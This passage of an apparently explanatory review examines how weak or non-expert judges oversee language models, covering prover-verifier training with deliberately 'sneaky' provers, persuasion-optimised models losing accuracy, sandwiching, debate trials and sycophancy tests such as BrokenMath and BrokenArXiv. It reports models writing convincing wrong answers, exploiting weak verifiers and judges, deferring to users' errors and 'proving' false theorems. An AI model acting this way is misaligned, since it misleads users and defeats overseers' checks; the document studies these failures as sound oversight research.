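Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. This need not conflict with Wen and colleagues' control, in which a perfect reward kept false approval low. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, which also falls when people reject right answers that they cannot follow. Rewarding only correctness does not encourage a model to be either persuasive or clear.

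Their alternative uses two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing those solutions are. Training proceeds in rounds.

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the answer key.
2. They tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions, and a sneaky one should write wrong solutions that look correct.
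3. They reward the prover for doing its assigned job convincingly.
4. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with a fresh verifier.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

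When a helpful prover writes a wrong solution that is more convincing than average, the penalty grows with how convincing the solution is. RLHF with raters who miss mistakes instead gives wrong solutions a higher reward the more convincing they are.

The researchers had 75 contractors judge the solutions, collecting nearly 16,000 verdicts. The contractors judged helpful solutions from later training rounds faster and more accurately. They judged those from the end of training about as well as solutions from before training, even though the model now got many more problems right. The model was still less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order, so tiredness or practice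 may have affected it.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. With a weak verifier, the prover eventually got fewer than 20% of problems right. The verifier had learned only from true labels, so its training data did not favour falsehoods, but it was too weak to resist a stronger model under heavy optimisation pressure. Retraining it on the prover's mistakes delayed the drop in accuracy, and within a certain range larger verifiers needed fewer rounds to become resistant. In the pilot, people did not become significantly better or worse at judging these solutions from one round to the next.

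This is encouraging mainly for fields with an answer key, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on knowing which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way might also write checkable answers in subjects without a key, but they trained on only one set of school problems and did not test this.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models optimized for persuasion, which is at most a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Almost 77,000 British adults took part, most of them discussing a political issue with a model meant to change their mind. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. They then applied best-of-N sampling to two versions of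 Llama 3.1, using the reward model to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.

This raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A language model with web search graded the claims, and its grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The drop in accuracy is small, and false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People were persuaded more by replies that made more claims. The reward model favoured those replies, and some of the extra claims were wrong.

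Fine-tuning the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations instead made their claims 4.89 points more accurate, with no significant effect on persuasion. Accuracy therefore depends on the training method as well as on the human reactions it learns from. The reward model only picked among replies the models could already write and didn't change their weights, so stronger training might have a larger effect in either direction.

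A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, a commercial model, shows a much bigger gap. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how it trained either version to explain the difference, which may have had nothing to do with raters.

### When the model and the rater are both ignorant

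Most evidence about raters who cannot check answers is confounded, because the subjects that raters know little about are often also sparsely covered in models' training data. An interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs appears in few texts and is familiar to few people. If a model makes more things up about rare drugs than about common ones, the cause may be training on raters' judgments, or it may just be the shortage of text about rare drugs.

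Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions about common drugs and 50% of questions about rare ones, and that raters catch 80% of its errors about common drugs and 20% about rare ones. For every 100 answers about each kind of drug, raters then approve 2 false answers about common drugs and 40 about rare ones. The difference is twentyfold because the model knows less about rare drugs and makes five times as many errors, and raters also know less about them and miss errors four times as often. The model could make five times as many errors about rare drugs even if raters' judgments had never influenced it.

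The dispute over the passages is a small example of the same confound, because the original code hid information from both the reward model and the model being trained, and the fix restored it to both.

| | Reward model sees the passage | Reward model does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the full passage | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Model sees a tenth of it | Not tested | Accuracy stayed close to chance |

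The most useful case is the top right, where a model has the information to answer correctly and its judge cannot tell whether the answer is correct. If accuracy still rose there, judges who cannot check answers would be less dangerous than Wen and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because true arguments are usually easier to make convincing. The case against such judges would be much stronger if the model learned to give convincing wrong answers even though it could have found the right ones. Someone with access to the repaired code could run this experiment without recruiting anyone, although a study with people would still be needed afterward.

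### An experiment that separates the two

The same separation is possible with real raters. A developer could have experts and non-experts label the same answers, then train one model on each set of labels.

1. Choose questions from one field with trustworthy answers, such as drug interactions. Ask the base policy each question several times, to learn which ones it usually gets right.
2. Generate pairs of answers once. Some should contain invented facts, some should abstain, and some should agree with a user's mistake.
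3. Have both groups choose between the answers in every pair, with the same instructions and the same amount of time.
4. Train a reward model on each set of labels, then train two copies of the base policy, one with each reward model, under the same optimisation pressure.
5. Compare the two copies on new questions, and show their wrong answers to judges who took no part in the labelling.

Both copies start with the same knowledge, so a consistent difference between them must come from the labels. If non-expert raters encourage fabrication, the copy trained on their labels should fabricate more, including on questions that the base policy usually got right. If missing knowledge is the main cause, both copies should fail about equally often and on mostly the same questions.

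Experts may also be more consistent than non-experts, and inconsistent labels make any reward model worse. To control for this, the developer could create a third set of labels by randomly flipping some of the experts' choices until they differ from the originals as often as the non-experts' choices do. Suppose non-experts disagree with experts 35% of the time, and experts prefer a true answer to a convincing false one 90% of the time. After the random flips, the true answer still wins 62% of these comparisons, which is a reward advantage of 0.49 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If real non-experts pick the true answer only 40% of the time, its advantage is −0.41. A blind spot shared by non-experts can cause this reversal, whereas random mistakes at this rate only weaken the preference for truth.

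There seems to be no published study of this kind. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) has a similar design. It takes about 155,000 comparisons that users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) voted on and has an AI judge relabel them. The judge agreed with the users 68% of the time. The study trains reward models on each kind of label and tests them on prompts that include some requiring specialist knowledge. But Arena users also supplied the votes on those prompts, so the comparison shows which labels better predict users' preferences, not which lead to true answers.

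*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues from earlier work that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve them further. If so, developers have a practical reason to stop using non-expert labels on difficult questions, whatever the experiment would show. But they still would not know whether the labels they have already used made their models more likely to invent things.

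The experiment would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. At the seven minutes per comparison that Fan and colleagues' annotators needed, each group would take about 1,000 hours to produce 8,525 labels, the number in Wen and colleagues' task-specific set. A developer could also stop after training the two reward models and compare their reward tilts and how they score the same true and false answers. This would show whether the non-experts' labels reward fabrication before anyone pays to train a language model on them.

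## Trials that compare non-expert judges with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often non-experts approve false answers by using questions that experts have already answered. They hide the experts' answers, ask non-experts to judge a model's answers, and then check those judgments against the experts' answers. If the conditions resemble real rating, the share of wrong answers that non-experts accept indicates how often their ratings would reward a false answer in training.

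### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than a second group of experts. The less capable group tries to make the model perform as well as it would if the experts supervised it. In one example, bilingual people first train a model to translate between English and French. People who know only one of the languages, with at most a dictionary for the other, then try to match that result.

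Cotra expected the non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to split a problem among many people. Cotra also agreed with a commenter that the experts and their data must stay out of the training completely. If non-experts could draw on the experts' answers, their success would not show how they would do on questions no expert had answered.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic, with two simplifications. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The researchers also departed from the design by showing participants the right answer after each question, to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their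 accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Questions that a web search does not settle

Sandwiching needs questions that non-experts get wrong even when they try hard. GPQA, a benchmark by Rein and colleagues, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote for this purpose. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results of GPQA's validation. Skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Specialists in the field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified in hindsight.

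The hardest part of the benchmark, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that two specialists both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the questions hard to look up and the answer key more trustworthy. However, the scores come from people who answered the questions themselves. A trial of judging would show them a model's answer and ask whether they accept it.

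GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, so judges would have about 120 wrong answers from Diamond to catch. Models have improved since then, and one that scores 95% makes only about ten mistakes. If judges accepted five of those ten, the model's actual false approval rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. More judges would hardly help, because they would all be judging the same ten mistakes, some of which might be errors in the answer key.

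Researchers could get more wrong answers by telling a strong model to argue for a wrong option, but those mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes unprompted. An older model makes plenty of unprompted mistakes, but its writing may be less persuasive. A trial of current models therefore needs either much harder questions or a very large number of them.

### Approval, correctness and false approval

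Suppose judges see 200 answers from a model before training and 200 after. The model gets 120 right both times. Before training, the judges approve 110 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. After training, they approve 112 of the right answers and 64 of the wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80% | 88% |
| Correctness | 60% | 60% |
| False approval rate | 62.5% | 80% |
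| Judge accuracy | 70% | 64% |

A developer who looked only at approval would see an 8-point improvement. Checking against the answer key shows that the model is no more accurate and that the judges now approve four out of five wrong answers. The number of correct verdicts, meaning approvals of right answers and rejections of wrong ones, falls from 140 to 128.

Blind acceptance of every answer would be right 60% of the time, so these judges beat it by 10 points before training and by 4 afterwards. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of right answers that judges reject, the margin over blind acceptance is

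$$(1-p)d - pf$$

Judges gain from each wrong answer they catch and lose from each right one they reject. They do better than accepting every answer only if $d/f$, the ratio of their detection rate to their wrongful rejection rate, is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are right. The ratio must exceed 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time, 3 for one that is right 75% of the time, and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The judges in the example detect 20% of wrong answers after training and reject about 7% of right ones, a ratio of about 3, so with a model that is right 75% of the time they would do no better than accepting every answer.

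Judges who are no more accurate than blind acceptance may still help in training. Blind acceptance can be very accurate, but it approves true and false answers alike, so a reward model could learn nothing about truth from it. Judges who approve 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones favour the truth slightly. The comparison with blind acceptance matters most when people are deciding which answers to believe.

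### Fair comparisons

False approval can rise after training even if no answer becomes more convincing. Suppose that, of the 80 wrong answers in the example, 40 contain an obvious mistake and 40 a subtle one. Judges accept 10 of the answers with obvious mistakes and all 40 with subtle ones, so the false approval rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If training fixes every obvious mistake, the rate rises to 100%, although the model has improved and the remaining wrong answers are unchanged. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did.

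Judges also should not know which version of the model wrote an answer, because they may trust the newer one more. But they need some idea of how reliable the model is, because ordinary users have one. A judge who believes a model is right half the time will read its answers differently from one who believes it is nearly always right.

Researchers can make capable people stand in for non-experts by limiting their time. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which most adults would understand if they had time to read it. This method is cheap, and the answer key is easy to verify. But help that works for rushed readers, who can check a quotation against the story, may fail for people who lack the knowledge to understand a source.

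### People who question the model

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could chat with a model scored higher than both the model and people working alone. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. There were two multiple-choice tasks with four options per question, one using the stories and the other using MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions.

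| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The study was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers dropped the best performer from each of the two groups because both outperformed the model without help and so did not count as non-experts. Dropping them makes it harder to see cases where assistance adds nothing.

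Participants said they learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to expose contradictions. They also found the model too deferential because it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings. Assistance raised their average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified.

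Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less impressive explanation: participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise taken the model's word for it. Those who got an exam question right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The researchers found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model.

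A rough calculation shows that this strategy could be enough. If people alone scored 57.2% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, they knew about 43%. Accepting the model's answer on the other 57% of questions would add 0.57 × 57.2%, or about 33 points, for a total of 76%. The participants actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't. Still, the participants could have reached their score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

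The number of messages is weaker evidence, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. The same calculation gives only 72% for those questions, below the observed 76.8%. Participants on that task often asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it, so they could check the model without already knowing the answer.

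Selective deference helps only while judges know things that the model doesn't, but sandwiching is meant to prepare for models that know everything their judges know.

### Two trials of deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two trials on subjects that few participants would know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (surgery in the main trial) and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, which meant that a participant who always accepted the model's answer would score 75%.

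In the preliminary trial, 192 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two short arguments by the model, one for each option (a "one-turn debate").

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both options | 73% |
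| Model alone | 75% |

The model helped people a great deal, but those who only chatted with it were significantly less accurate than the model. The accuracy of the group that read both arguments did not differ significantly from the model's. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version, reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, which is the kind of help non-expert judges need. This finding was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

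The extended version also shows how participants ended up less accurate than the model. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a detection rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected the model's answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right. Their detection rate was therefore about twice their rate of rejecting correct answers, but it had to be three times as high for them to match a model that was 75% accurate.

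Even the 38% figure overstates the judges' ability. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, people did find a contradiction or work out the right answer from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would fail with a model that was consistently wrong.

In the main trial, 106 British freelancers, selected after a short practice task, answered 48 questions over several weeks. They first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. One group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

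The group with the research questions scored 73% and the other group 74%, not a significant difference. Neither group beat blind acceptance, even after about 16 hours of research per person. When experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, they thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. A wrong answer about hearsay may mention several real exceptions to the rule, and each one that a reader confirms makes the answer look better, even if none applies to the case. The research still had some value, because participants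 moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

Ten other people did the same task with web search but no AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 in the main group without research questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random. But the results suggest that seeing the model's answer makes people more likely to reach the same verdicts, including the same mistakes, which combining their votes would not remove.

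Weak financial incentives do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Later participants in the main trial could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but those without research questions scored 74% with or without it. The instructions changed at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of motivation, but the result fits the view that these judges mainly lacked knowledge.

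The trials used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions and might write more useful guidance. Fewer mistakes would also make it harder for judges to be more accurate than if they accepted every answer without checking. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern two simple kinds of help and provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

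### Criticism from a second model

A developer could give judges a written criticism of each answer. For example, a critic could point out that a cited trial does not exist, which the judge can confirm by searching for it. Bowman and colleagues include this among the methods worth testing and cite 2022 work on it by Saunders and colleagues.

A critic told to find faults will also find them in good answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and judges without help catch 3 of the 10 wrong ones. With criticism they catch 7, but the criticism also persuades them to reject 5 more right answers, so they make one more mistake overall. A trial of criticism should therefore report both how often judges catch wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. It should also include a realistic share of right answers, because any critic that finds faults would look good in a trial that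 shows judges only flawed answers.

GPT-4's research questions in the main trial resemble mild criticism, and they did not help people do better than they would have by deferring to the model. The arguments for both options in the preliminary trial are closer to criticism, because one of the two always opposed the model's own answer. With those arguments, people did at best as well as the model. Neither is a fair test of a model trained to find specific errors and show where they are.

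### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that false claims are easier to attack than true ones, so that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once the opponent points it out. For example, a patient reading a debate about Paxlovid would see one side mention ritonavir, and the other side would have to respond.

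Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such comparisons, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024). Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In some of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read.

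When a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts its answer scores 50%, however much the model knows, so debate is being compared with a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that the assignment makes consultancy artificially weak, because the model must defend answers it would not have chosen. The fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose, as it did for Recchia and colleagues' participants.

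Assigning sides is still useful because it gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones and resembles the situation in which a model has learned to mislead. But it cannot show whether debate works better than asking a fairly honest model and believing its answer.

Kenton and colleagues tested the open versions with weak AI judges in place of people. According to Recchia and colleagues' extended version, debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model's own answer was wrong and worse when it was right. This is the trade-off in the formula for blind acceptance, since an opponent who helps judges reject wrong answers can also persuade them to reject right ones.

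Two newer trials used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each participant gave a first answer, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered again.

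| Trial | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Little-known developments | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In both trials, debate improved people's answers and consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 trial, a single consultant's arguments also made some well-informed people less accurate. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% among judges with mainstream views whose consultant argued against their first answer.

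The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' trial is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, and some of its members would have improved by changing their minds at random. Judging from the percentages, the group had only about 92 people, so its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The pooled result is more convincing. When the researchers combined this group with another arm, in which people read debates before discussing them in groups, accuracy after the debate was about 61%.

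Neither trial shows that reading a debate works better than accepting the model's own answer. Both assigned the consultant's position, so no participant saw the answer the model would have chosen itself. Carro and colleagues' results for AI judges suggest that accepting a model's answer would have been hard to beat. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, was right about 85% of the time on the same kind of questions before reading any debate. Anyone who had accepted its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates between copies of Opus 4.5.

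Deferring to a model looks like a good strategy when the model is well informed and honest, but debate is meant for cases where people cannot count on that honesty. A developer who wants better votes from non-experts would still need to know whether debate helps them once they have already seen the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' later trial did not include that comparison.

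Their trial does support combining judgements. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy further. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so a developer could discard the less confident votes. This would have been riskier in Recchia and colleagues' main trial, where research made people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

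Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a developer using its verdicts as a reward would have got more accurate ones without the debate. Training debaters on a judge's verdicts could also bring back the original problem. Carro and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

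## Tests that need no expert when the answer is read

A debate judge has to look for a mistake without knowing where it is or whether there is one. A tester can make the search much easier by planting a mistake in the question, or by asking two questions whose answers cannot both be right. A layperson or a simple program can then score the answers, although writing the questions may still take an expert.

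### The same question with and without an opinion

Researchers often test for sycophancy with paired prompts.

1. Ask the model a neutral question and compare its answer with an answer key.
2. Keep only the questions that it got right.
3. Ask those questions again in a new conversation, adding a wrong opinion from the user.
4. Count how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and 18 of those answers become wrong when the user suggests something false. Its reversal rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. The other 40 questions don't count, because a model that repeats the user's mistake there may lack the correct information.

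Sharma and colleagues applied this idea to 15 famous poems that every model in their study could attribute correctly. They wrote 300 requests to analyze the poems, each naming the wrong poet, and used a program to search the replies for both poets' names. A reply failed if it contained the wrong name without the right one. For example, a model that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" attributed it to Sylvia Plath when the user did. This check requires no knowledge of poetry, but it would pass a reply that discusses Plath's "Song" and mentions Donne as an influence.

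In another of their tests, the user suggested a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question and added "but I'm really not sure". Even this hesitant suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected of the five models, all from 2023.

Lucky guesses can inflate the reversal rate. Suppose each question has two options, and a model knows 50 of the answers and guesses the other 50. It gets about 75 right at first, 25 of them by luck. If the tester repeats those 75 questions without adding an opinion, the model will get about 12 or 13 of the lucky ones wrong, a reversal rate of roughly 17% without any sycophancy. Testers can correct for this by also repeating the neutral question and subtracting the reversals that occur without an added opinion.

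Paired prompts cannot detect a falsehood that the model tells everyone, since the second step removes those questions. They also need an answer key.

### Opposite opinions and no answer key

A tester can show that some answers are wrong even if nobody knows which. Suppose a patient says she believes her new herbal supplement interacts with verapamil, and in a separate conversation another patient says she believes the same supplement doesn't. If the model agrees with both, at least one of its replies is wrong, and a reader can see this without knowing any pharmacology.

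Suppose the tester tries 100 such pairs, which gives 200 answers, and the model endorses both views in 30 of them. Each of those 30 pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. In general, if the model endorses both views in a share $c$ of $n$ pairs, then

$$\text{error rate} \geq \frac{c \, n}{2n} = \frac{c}{2}$$

The true error rate could be much higher. In the other 70 pairs, the model may have taken the same side both times and still been wrong. If it was wrong both times in all 70, the error rate is 85%.

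A test with an answer key gives some idea of how close the bound can be to the true error rate. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model, also called Euston, to judge statements from mathematics papers. They tested it on 200 pairs, each containing a true statement and a corrupted version of it. The model gave both statements the same verdict in about 59% of pairs, so at least 29.5% of its verdicts were wrong. According to the answer key, about 36% were wrong. Contradictions accounted for most of the errors because, when the model gave different verdicts, it was right about both statements 84% of the time. The gap would have been wider for a model with firm misconceptions.

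The bound holds only if the two views cannot both be true and the model endorses each one. "Coffee is good for you" and "coffee is bad for you" can both be partly right, and a model that tells each patient "you may have a point" has not contradicted itself. The tester has to exclude such cases, or the calculation will overstate the errors.

### False theorems

Another approach puts the falsehood into the task itself. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A language model used the official solutions to turn the problems into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the statements and discarded those that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false, leaving 504. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest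 possible areas of a hexagon. In the altered version, it is to prove that the difference is 40.

The researchers asked ten models to solve the altered problems and counted how often each claimed to have proved a false statement. GPT-5 did this least often, at 29.0% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.1 most often, at 70.2%. An AI judge with access to the original problems classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

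Some of these failures reflect weak mathematical ability. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.7% of the time when it could not solve the original and 21.5% of the time when it could. The 21.5% figure is the better measure of sycophancy because it covers only problems the model could solve. Paired prompts use only questions the model got right for the same reason.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder test of newer models called BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made by altering results from research papers that appeared between February and April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or responds that it cannot prove it. The table compares these scores with the same models' accuracy on ordinary research questions.

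| Model | Did not claim to prove the false statement | Answered research questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

The models differ far more in the first column than in the second, so mathematical ability explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 could answer most of the research questions, yet it claimed to prove more than 95% of the false statements.

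Scoring requires little mathematical skill because any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so the AI judge only has to check whether the reply attempts a proof. The researchers checked its labels by hand and found them almost perfectly accurate. This method cannot detect a bad proof of a true theorem, which a non-expert is just as likely to miss. It also works only if the original paper was right.

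### Illogical requests and invented terms

A similar test in medicine relies on many drugs having two names. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the advice makes no sense, and anyone with a list of drug names can check this. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly.

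GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs tested. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 cases. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. They already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it without the reminder.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The task also involves persuasive writing, and a model that writes a misleading letter on request might still answer correctly when a patient asks whether the generic is safer.

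Testers can also invent the subject of the question. For example, they can make up a drug name, search for it to confirm that no such drug exists, and ask the model for the usual dose. If the model gives a dose, it has made that dose up. The main risk is that the name resembles a real drug's, because a model could reasonably treat it as a misspelling.

BullshitBench v2 asks meaningless questions built from real terms. Its 100 questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three AI judges decide whether a model clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem or answers as if nothing were wrong. Arena, which published the benchmark, reports clear rejection rates from 2% for models such as GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting models reason for longer did not reliably help, and it made several model families worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning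 may teach models to solve whatever problem they are given rather than question it.

Claude models took the top 11 places on BullshitBench, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 48%, but GPT-5.4 did far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the false theorems in BrokenArXiv. Recognising a meaningless question and doubting a well-formed theorem are apparently different skills, so a developer that measured only one could misjudge the other.

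The BullshitBench scores may also depend on how models phrase their replies. The three judges agree only about 80% of the time, and they give only partial credit to a reply that points out the problem but then tries to be useful. A critique of the benchmark, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, argues that it rewards blunt refusal as much as the ability to detect nonsense. The concern is fair, but part of its evidence is weak. The critique reports a correlation above 0.95 between a model's score and its agreement with any of the top models. The top models reject most of the questions, so another model can agree with them often only if it also rejects most questions. The correlation would therefore be high whatever the benchmark measured.

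### Citations

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim. A program can check whether the source exists by looking up its title or case number in a catalogue. To check whether it supports the claim, someone has to open the source and compare the two.

The second check matters most for tools that search a database before they answer, because their sources are usually real. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three such tools for legal research, along with GPT-4. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them in advance so they could not choose questions to favor or hurt a tool, and reviewed the answers by hand.

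Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Checking only whether the cited sources exist would probably have missed many of these failures. The products have changed since 2024, so these figures may be out of date.

A layperson can do part of the second check by searching a judgment for a quotation, but a thorough check of support can still require a lawyer. The layperson may not be able to tell whether the quoted passage is the court's ruling or its summary of the losing side's argument, or whether a later court overturned the decision.

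A model can also improve its score by citing less. Suppose two models each make ten claims. The first cites a source for every claim, and eight of the sources support their claims. The second cites sources for only four claims, and all four sources support them. The second model scores higher on citations but leaves six claims without support, compared with two for the first. A tester should therefore report the share of all claims that have a supporting source as well as the share of citations that support their claims. Neither figure shows whether the sources are right.

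### Rewordings and linked questions

Consistency checks apply the idea behind the opposite-opinions test to other logical relationships. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, designed them for questions whose answers people cannot verify. The tester asks the model a set of questions whose true answers must obey some rule. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

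They tried this on forecasts, which nobody can mark until the events happen, using four rules.

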